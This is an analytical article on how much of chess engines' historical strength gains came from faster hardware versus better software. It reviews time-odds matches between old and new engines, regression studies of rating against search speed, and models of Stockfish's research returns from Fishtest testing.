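The main problem is that Crafty improved more slowly than the best engines. It gained 360 points over 15 years, or 24 a year, about half the rate on the lists. Hyatt said that Crafty had been competitive with any program in the mid-1990s but in 2010 was about 300 points behind Rybka on the rating lists, or perhaps 200 without opening books. Adding those 200 to 300 points to the software gain raises its share to 41–45%. The result also rests on only two measured halvings. At 60 points per doubling instead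 of 80, hardware would have added 600 points, and software, with the same adjustment for Crafty's lag, could have added slightly more.

### Stockfish on the computers of the 1990s

Hippke's Stockfish 8 figures estimate how strong a modern program would have been on old computers. CCRL rated the engine at 3302 on its Athlon reference hardware, where it searched about 17.5 million nodes per move. Hippke played it against itself with half the time, then halved the time again, and subtracted each rating difference from 3302. Hippke then used old benchmark results to match each node count to a year. A 500 MHz Pentium III from 1999 ran Stockfish 8 at 127,000 nodes per second, and a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 ran it at 6,200.

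By this estimate, Stockfish 8 running on an ordinary 1997 computer would have played at the level of the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Programs available at the time did not reach that level on ordinary computers until about 2006. *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) had earlier put the date for Stockfish 8 at 1994, on a 100 MHz 486 processor. The newer estimate is more credible because it used measured node speeds instead of general processor ratings.

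"Kasparov's level" is a loose standard, since CCRL's scale is only weakly linked to human ratings. Hippke also subtracted rating differences from self-play, which tend to be too large, from a rating earned against varied opponents. That probably makes Stockfish look weaker on slow machines than it would have been. But Hippke also kept the memory constant, which may have given Stockfish more memory than an old computer had.

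### Old engines with more time

In 2014 two strong players claimed that engines had improved over the previous ten years only because computers had become faster. Silver tested this for the chess company ChessBase in *Komodo 8* (2014), running the engine Komodo 8 on a smartphone against Deep Shredder 10, a top engine of 2006, on a quad-core i7. Komodo took about 50 times longer on the phone than on the i7 to search the starting position to the same depth. Each side had 15 minutes plus ten seconds per move, and each engine played both sides of three openings. Komodo won four games and drew two.

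Six games is a small sample. If the engines had been equally strong, Komodo would still have had a 1 in 16 chance of winning all four decisive games. One reader argued that the i7 was only eight to ten times faster, but another ran a chess engine on similar devices and found a 41-fold difference. A more serious objection is that a 2006 program may not make full use of a 2014 processor.

Running both engines on one processor with different time limits avoids that doubt about relative speed. Roman Zhukov did this in *Stockfish 11 at 120k nodes per move* (2020), with a Stockfish version from just before NNUE against Fruit 2.1. Stockfish had eight seconds plus 0.04 seconds per move, and 8 megabytes of memory for storing positions. Fruit had 140 minutes plus 40 seconds per move, and 256 megabytes. Stockfish won 52 games, drew 37 and lost 11, a lead of 151 rating points. Because it won with about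 a thousandth of Fruit's time, the compute-equivalent gain was more than 1,000. If Fruit gains no more than about 112 points per doubling at such long thinking times, it would need at least 2,500 times as much computing power as Stockfish to match it.

This result challenges Hyatt's view that hardware accounted for most of the rating gains, at least for the period since Fruit. In *The future of computer chess*, Ronald de Man estimated that single-core speed rose less than tenfold between 2005 and 2020, which is at most 3.3 doublings. The gains from software were equivalent to more than ten doublings.

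Agron Kovaci tested more recent engines in *The 100:1 Time Odds Massacre* (2026). Stockfish 18 beat Houdini 6.03 by 65.5–34.5 on one core, with one-hundredth of Houdini's time. Houdini then played 20 modern engines with the same time advantage, and after 400 games Kovaci reported a score of 50.6%. The compute-equivalent gain over Houdini was thus close to 100 for that field as a whole. Both engines ran on a processor with AVX2, so part of this gain depends on instructions that older chips lack.

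The Stockfish project has made the most precise measurements. *Useful data*, a page from its wiki, compares versions 14 and 17, with about 72,000 games at each setting. In games of 10 seconds plus 0.1 seconds per move, version 14 needed about six times as much time to match version 17. In games of 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move, it needed about 16 times as much. The second figure is an extrapolation, because version 14 was given at most eight times as much time and was still behind.

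The table also includes a match between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13, which the next part covers. The last column shows each factor as doublings per year between the two releases.

| Older engine | Newer engine | Computing power for the older engine | Newer engine's score | Software doublings per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit 2.1 (2005) | Stockfish (April 2020) | 1,000× | 70.5% | over 0.67 |
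| Deep Shredder 10 (2006) | Komodo 8 (2014) | about 50× | 83% | over 0.7 |
| Stockfish 3 (2013) | Stockfish 13 (2021) | 32× | 50% | 0.64 |
| Houdini 6.03 (2017) | Stockfish 18 (2026) | 100× | 65.5% | over 0.8 |
| Stockfish 14 (2021) | Stockfish 17 (2024) | 6× (short games) | 50% | 0.8 |
| Stockfish 14 (2021) | Stockfish 17 (2024) | 16× (longer games) | 50% | 1.25 |

The rates are similar, although the testers used different engines and conditions. The rates also show that software kept improving after 2021, when the top ratings on the CCRL and CEGT lists levelled off. With one of the wiki's opening books, version 17's lead over version 14 at equal time fell from 108 points in the short games to 72 in the longer ones, even though the compute-equivalent gain rose.

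The project also uses a rating that counts pairs of games, in which the engines play an opening once with each colour. It is

100 × log10((2a + b) / (2c + d)),

where a is the number of pairs in which the newer engine scored two points, b those in which it scored one and a half, d those in which it scored half a point and c those in which it scored nothing. Tied pairs drop out. On this scale version 17's lead with the same book grew from 155 to 205.

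### Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13

Hippke's other experiment compared software and hardware progress directly. For each period Hippke chose a good processor that cost less than about $1,000: an Intel i7-4770K for 2013 and an AMD 5950X for 2021. With all cores in use, the processors ran Stockfish at 10 million and 78 million nodes per second, about an eightfold gain. In games of 30 seconds or less, Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much computing power as Stockfish 13 to match it, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 35. Hippke recommended at least 100 games per setting and assumed, without testing, that longer games would give a similar result.

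Hippke also reported that eight times the computing power raised Stockfish 3's rating by 189 points. The gap between the versions was 379 points on CCRL's list and 631 in the Stockfish team's tests. Since 189 is 50% of 379 and 30% of 631, Hippke concluded that computing power explained 30 to 50% of progress in chess.

That calculation is wrong because CCRL rated both versions on the same reference hardware. The 379 points therefore reflect only the software gain, and the 189 points from hardware are additional. The hardware share is then 189 / (189 + 379), or 33%. With the 631-point self-play gap, it is 189 / (189 + 631), or 23%.

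Even the corrected shares mix different units. The 379 points come from games against many opponents, the 631 from games between Stockfish versions, and the 189 apparently from Hippke's own fast games. The 189 is also hard to reconcile with the 32-fold result. It averages 63 points for each of three doublings. If later doublings add no more than earlier ones, the five doublings in a 32-fold increase would add at most 315 points, which is less than either measured gap.

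Counting doublings avoids the problem. Hardware improved by three doublings and software by five, so hardware contributed three of the eight, or 37.5%. But much of the hardware gain came from having 16 cores instead of four. Speed per core only about doubled, so on a single core, hardware would account for roughly one doubling of six.

The difference between 379 and 631 is partly due to self-play. Two versions of one engine share many strengths and weaknesses, so a small improvement can decide more games between them than it would against unrelated opponents. Shorter games also produce larger rating gaps. Computer Chess Index puts Stockfish 15.1 ahead of Stockfish 8 by 456 points in games of about eight seconds, 317 in one-minute games and 302 in games of over two minutes. In the project's five-second games, Stockfish 15 was 174 points ahead of Stockfish 12 with a balanced opening book, compared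 with 56 on CCRL's main list. CCRL's old BayesElo settings probably also widened the difference.

### Adaptation to faster computers

All these splits also depend on how much computing power the tester gives the engines. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made this argument in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), which divides progress into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. A technique that helps only in a deep search would have been useless in 1995, but it counts as a software gain when the old and new engines both run on a modern machine.

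Christiano proposed two matches and offered up to $10,000 for a convincing test. In the first, the old engine runs on the hardware of its day, and the tester finds how little computing power the new engine needs to beat it. This measures improvement at the task the old programmers were working on. In the second, the new engine runs on modern hardware, and the tester finds how much more computing power the old engine needs to catch up. That factor should be larger because it includes the new engine's adaptation to modern hardware. He wanted the tests to use the same amount of memory as the old machines had, and to leave out endgame tables and learned knowledge that took more computing power to produce than the old programmers could have afforded.

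Hippke later compared Stockfish 8 with Fritz, the 1995 world computer champion, and Christiano interpreted the results. They chose Stockfish 8 to exclude neural networks. Modern algorithms would have cut the spending on computing power needed to win the 1995 championship by a factor of about 50, and modern hardware would have cut it by a factor of well over 1,000. These factors equal about 5.6 doublings for software and at least ten for hardware. Christiano added that software matters more if the goal is the playing strength of 2015, because no practical amount of computing power would bring the old algorithms to that level.

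Zhukov's match supports him. The compute-equivalent gain is over 1,000 for Fruit but only about 50 for the 1995 Fritz, even though Fruit is ten years newer and software should have improved less since its release. Zhukov used a later Stockfish, but most of the difference probably comes from Fruit searching many more nodes, which put it on a flatter part of its curve. The rise from six to 16 between Stockfish 14 and 17 fits the same pattern.

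De Man doubted that modern engines are badly suited to old computers. In the forum discussion with fierz, he pointed out that developers tune them in very fast games. A fast game on a new computer involves about as many nodes as a normal game on one 100 times slower, so the tuning should suit the older machine well. Hyatt replied that nobody was checking which modern techniques would be better left out at that speed. Another participant had run Stockfish 6 on a modem at 4,200 nodes per second against MChess, a 1990s engine searching 300,000 nodes per second. MChess scored 1.5 points in 14 games, which supports de Man's view, although the two programs don't count nodes in the same way.

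His argument applies less well to large neural networks. Hippke found that Leela needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000 on 1990s hardware. The argument also doesn't cover the computing power used in development, such as Fishtest's. In *The future of computer chess*, Kominek called the relationship between hardware and software a "causal loop" that no one can fully untangle. A time-odds match can measure how much less computing power a new engine needs during a game, but not how much of that saving its developers could have found using 1995 computers.

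## Estimates from historical data

Time-odds matches need old programs that still run, so they can't cover most of the history of computer chess. Several researchers have worked instead from records of how strong programs were and how fast their computers ran. They estimate how many rating points a doubling of computing power adds, multiply by the number of doublings, and credit software with whatever is left:

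software gain = total gain − (points per doubling × number of doublings)

Estimating the total rating gain from hardware and software requires ratings that reflect both faster computers and better programs. The Swedish list, SSDF, can be used for this because its testers moved to newer machines over the years. The CCRL and CEGT trends can't, because both lists hold computing power roughly constant.

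### Half hardware, half software

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) estimated that chess programs had gained about 50 points a year over four decades. The evidence was "very noisy" but consistent with hardware accounting for about half of the gain. For recent years, Grace took the top ratings from archived copies of the CCRL, CEGT and SSDF lists. For earlier years, the sources included Wikipedia's record of SSDF's year-end leaders, whose ratings rose by 50 points a year from 1985 to 2007, and L. Stephen Coles's 1994 estimate that ratings had risen by about 40 points a year since 1960. Grace also used historical ratings that Luke Muehlhauser compiled in 2011.

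Estimates of how much faster hardware raises ratings came from a few comparisons. In the 1970s Ken Thompson played versions of his program Belle against each other and found that searching one level deeper added about 200 points at ratings between 1400 and 2000, and less at higher ratings. David Levy and Monroe Newborn estimated that searching one more level takes six times the speed. Together these figures give about 77 points per doubling of speed.

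A later comparison gives a much smaller gain from doubling processor speed. In 2008 SSDF doubled its processor speed, quadrupled the number of cores and moved to a 64-bit system, and the average program gained 120 points. Using CCRL's ratings of Rybka, Grace allowed about 30 points for the 64-bit system and 30 to 60 for each doubling of cores, which leaves 0 to 30 for the faster processor. Grace called these numbers close to chess forum folklore, but the folklore figure for doubling processor speed was 60 points, at least twice as much. If computing power doubles every two years, a range of 0 to 77 points per doubling puts hardware's share of a 50-point annual gain anywhere from nothing to 77%. "Half" is a reasonable middle value, but the data leave it very uncertain.

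Grace also concluded that nearly all progress since 2006 had come in one jump, when Rybka 3 appeared in 2008. Progress appeared this concentrated partly because the 2012 changes to the lists' scales hid later gains, such as Houdini's over Rybka.

If hardware supplied half of SSDF's 50 points a year, software supplied about 25 a year before 2007. That is close to the 24 points a year that Hyatt measured for Crafty. The best engines on CCRL have since gained about 50 points a year on constant hardware, so the rate of software progress would have roughly doubled. This comparison is rough because the lists use different scales and opponents.

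Later summaries have added no new evidence. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* repeats, "with low confidence", Grace's overall result that software gains in six fields were 50 to 100% as large as hardware gains. The page has had no new chess data since 2013.

### Correlated trends

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, attributed far more to hardware. Their data run from Alex Bernstein's program of 1957 to Komodo 13.1 at the World Computer Chess Championship of 2019. Up to 2006 they used games against people, and after that championship games between programs. They measured computing power as positions searched per second and fitted a straight line to 31 programs:

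Elo = 1,078 + 242 × log10(positions per second)

On the fitted line, a tenfold increase in computing power goes with 242 more rating points, or 73 per doubling. The Deep Blue team had assumed a similar 200 points per tenfold increase when it planned the machine that beat Kasparov. Computing power grew by 38% a year, a factor of 10^0.14, and ratings rose by 37.6 points a year. According to the line, computing power accounts for about 34 of those points (0.14 × 242), or 90%. The line explains 88% of the variation in ratings, and Thompson and colleagues attribute only the other 12% to everything else, including better algorithms.

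But software improved over the same years, and the line has no separate term for it. Suppose that a tenfold increase in computing power is worth 121 points and that better software adds 17 points a year on any computer. Computing power takes about seven years to grow tenfold, and in that time software adds another 121 points. Programs with ten times the computing power are then 242 points stronger, as the line predicts, but hardware caused only half of the gain. In general, if a tenfold increase is worth b points, software adds s points a year, and the base-10 logarithm of computing power grows by g a year, the fitted slope is about b + s/g. A close fit doesn't show that hardware caused the whole gain, because two steady trends fit each other closely whatever the cause.

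Thompson and colleagues tested for this by analysing changes from one program to the next instead of the ratings. This mostly removes a steady trend, so the estimated effect of computing power depends on whether unusually large increases in speed coincide with unusually large rating gains. The estimate fell from 242 points to 93, with a standard error of 55, and computing power explained 3% of the variation. At 93 points, hardware would account for 13 of the 37.6 points a year, or 35%. The 95% range runs from slightly below zero to about 200, so it includes 121 but not 242.

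This test probably understates hardware's effect. As Thompson and colleagues point out, it only detects immediate benefits, and programmers may need years to make full use of a faster computer. Errors in the recorded speeds also push the estimate towards zero. For their main result, Thompson and colleagues rely on engineers' experiments, which establish that more computing power improves performance but don't measure how much of the historical gain came from hardware.

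Deep Blue provides a check on the line. It could search 200 million positions per second, while Stockfish searched 78 million on the 2021 desktop processor in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. The line therefore predicts a rating of 3087 for Deep Blue and 2988 for Stockfish. But Deep Blue played at about Kasparov's level, and modern Stockfish is hundreds of points stronger than any human. Faster search can't explain this gain, because Stockfish searched fewer positions per second than Deep Blue. Search speed also depends partly on software, since a better-written program searches more positions per second on the same chip.

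### Targets and the order of steps

Tom Adamczewski's *The relative importance of hardware and software progress* (2022) also found that hardware contributed more than software. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) reports that Adamczewski examined how chess engines improved with clock speed held fixed and found hardware roughly twice as important as software. That would make hardware's share two-thirds, the same as in Hyatt's Crafty experiment. Later, though, Erdil and Besiroglu cite the study as finding that hardware accounted for only "slightly more" of the improvement. Fixing the clock speed removes only part of hardware's effect if the processors differ, because newer chips do more work per cycle.

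Any such ratio depends on the target that researchers choose. As with Fritz and Stockfish 8, software looks more important when the target is harder. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that in image recognition, better algorithms took 7.7 months to halve the computing power needed for the easiest target and 0.7 months for the hardest.

The share of the gains credited to hardware also depends on the order in which researchers add them up. In the time-odds matches, doubling the time per move from eight seconds to 16 added 112 points for Fruit 2.1 but only 24 for Stockfish 14. Someone who upgrades the computer before the program would credit hardware with 112 points, while the opposite order gives it 24. Erdil and Besiroglu avoid choosing an order by averaging over all possible ones, a method known as Shapley values, which gives 68 points here. This is a sensible convention, but the average doesn't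 show that a faster computer was worth over four times as much to Fruit as to Stockfish.

### Returns to Stockfish research

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, studied how software progress depends on the effort that goes into it. They turned Stockfish's rating gains into efficiency factors, which estimate the compute-equivalent gain between versions:

efficiency factor = exp(rating gain / 142.987)

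The constant comes from the Stockfish project's measurements of how much a speedup adds to the rating. It makes each doubling of efficiency worth about 99 points.

For research effort, they used the number of tests that Fishtest completed per day. They then fitted an equation from the economics of growth:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

The left side is the growth rate of efficiency A. On the right, I is research effort and θ is a constant. A positive λ means more testing speeds up progress, and a positive β means progress gets harder as the engine improves. The estimates are 0.392 for λ and 0.476 for β. Doubling the number of tests would therefore raise the rate of progress by about 31%, and each doubling of efficiency would lower it by about 28%.

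Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort. Here it is 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15, so if testing grows steadily by 10% a year, efficiency eventually grows by about 8% a year. Simply dividing the observed growth in efficiency (55% a year) by the growth in testing (23% a year) gives a much higher figure, 2.4, but this can mislead when growth has not settled to a steady rate. With returns of 0.825, 23% annual growth in testing would eventually support only about 19% annual growth in efficiency, so the model implies that Stockfish's early pace could not last.

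The introduction of NNUE in 2020 complicates the estimate because efficiency jumped almost at once. Such a jump would be practically impossible in a model with ordinary random noise, so Erdil and colleagues used a distribution that allows occasional large gains. Even then, jumps of that size were uncommon in their simulations. They also fitted the model to the first 80% of the data, which included the jump, and predicted the rest. A model in which testing affected progress did only slightly better than one in which it did not.

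Causation may also run in the other direction. Volunteers may offer more computing time when Stockfish is improving quickly, or developers may submit more tests when they have promising ideas. Erdil and colleagues looked for but did not find a way to separate these effects. The link between testing and progress is statistically significant (p = 0.004), but we can't infer from it how much faster Stockfish would have improved with more computers.

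The conversion from ratings to efficiency is also unreliable. The table compares the formula with the time-odds results from Hippke and the Stockfish wiki.

| Versions | Source of rating gap | Gap | Factor from the formula | Factor in matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 3 and 13 | CCRL | 379 | 14× | 32× |
| Stockfish 3 and 13 | Self-play | 631 | 82× | 32× |
| Stockfish 14 and 17 | Self-play, short games | 108 | 2.1× | about 6× |
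| Stockfish 14 and 17 | Self-play, longer games | 72 | 1.7× | about 16× |

Erdil and colleagues used self-play ratings, which give 6.4 doublings of efficiency between Stockfish 3 and 13 instead of the five in Hippke's match. If the same 27% excess applied throughout their data, the estimated returns would fall from 0.825 to about 0.65. For newer versions, however, the formula misses most of the efficiency gain, because draws hold down their rating gaps and a doubling of time adds far fewer than 99 points. Some of the estimated slowdown may therefore come from the rating scale rather than from harder research.

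### Computing power used in development

The uncounted computing power behind Stockfish's development is very large. For version 15, Stockfish's developers tested nearly 13,000 changes and kept the best 200. Volunteers' computers played roughly a billion games in a year on Fishtest, Stockfish's testing system, while CCRL's entire blitz list has fewer than two million games. If each Fishtest game kept one core busy for half a minute, a single core would need about 950 years to play a billion.

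In the model of Erdil and colleagues, with λ at 0.392, running a tenth as many tests would cut the rate of progress to about 40% of what it was. This rough estimate shares all the model's weaknesses, and growth in testing reflects more volunteers as well as faster machines. If it is even roughly right, cheap computing power caused a substantial part of what the lists record as software progress.

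Training the networks takes additional computing power, which the count of Fishtest tests doesn't include. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a similar dependence in AI research, where a University of Chicago team found that the largest algorithmic advances took a lot of computing power to develop and validate.

Whether a neural network's contribution counts as hardware or software depends on the question. Someone choosing an engine can treat a finished network as software, since copying it to another computer costs almost nothing. But an estimate of how far chess programs would have come without faster computers also has to count the hardware used in development.

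In the forum discussion where Kominek posted his results, Thorsten Czub suggested trying to beat Ed Schröder's old Mephisto Nigel Short program on the same kind of hardware, a 5 MHz 6502 processor with 64 kilobytes of program memory and 8 kilobytes of working memory. A modern Stockfish network would not fit in that memory. A win would show that newer programming ideas help even on such a small machine. A strict test would also require the new program to be developed using only computers of the time.

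### Graphics cards

Even a full count of computing power would not show how much of the gain from graphics cards is due to hardware and how much to software. Leela's strength depends on its network and the card together, while Stockfish can't use the card. Averaging over the order of the hardware and software steps would split the joint gain equally between them, but only because the method always splits joint gains that way.

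The choice of unit for computing power can reverse the result. Thompson and colleagues measured computing power in chess by positions searched. Leela searches far fewer positions than Stockfish, so by this measure it uses less computing power, and its strength looks like software progress. For Go, they counted arithmetic operations per second instead. Leela runs on a graphics card, which performs far more of these than an ordinary processor, so by that measure much of its strength would look like hardware progress.

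Removing Leela from the lists would not fully separate the two either, since a Leela network helped to train Stockfish 19.
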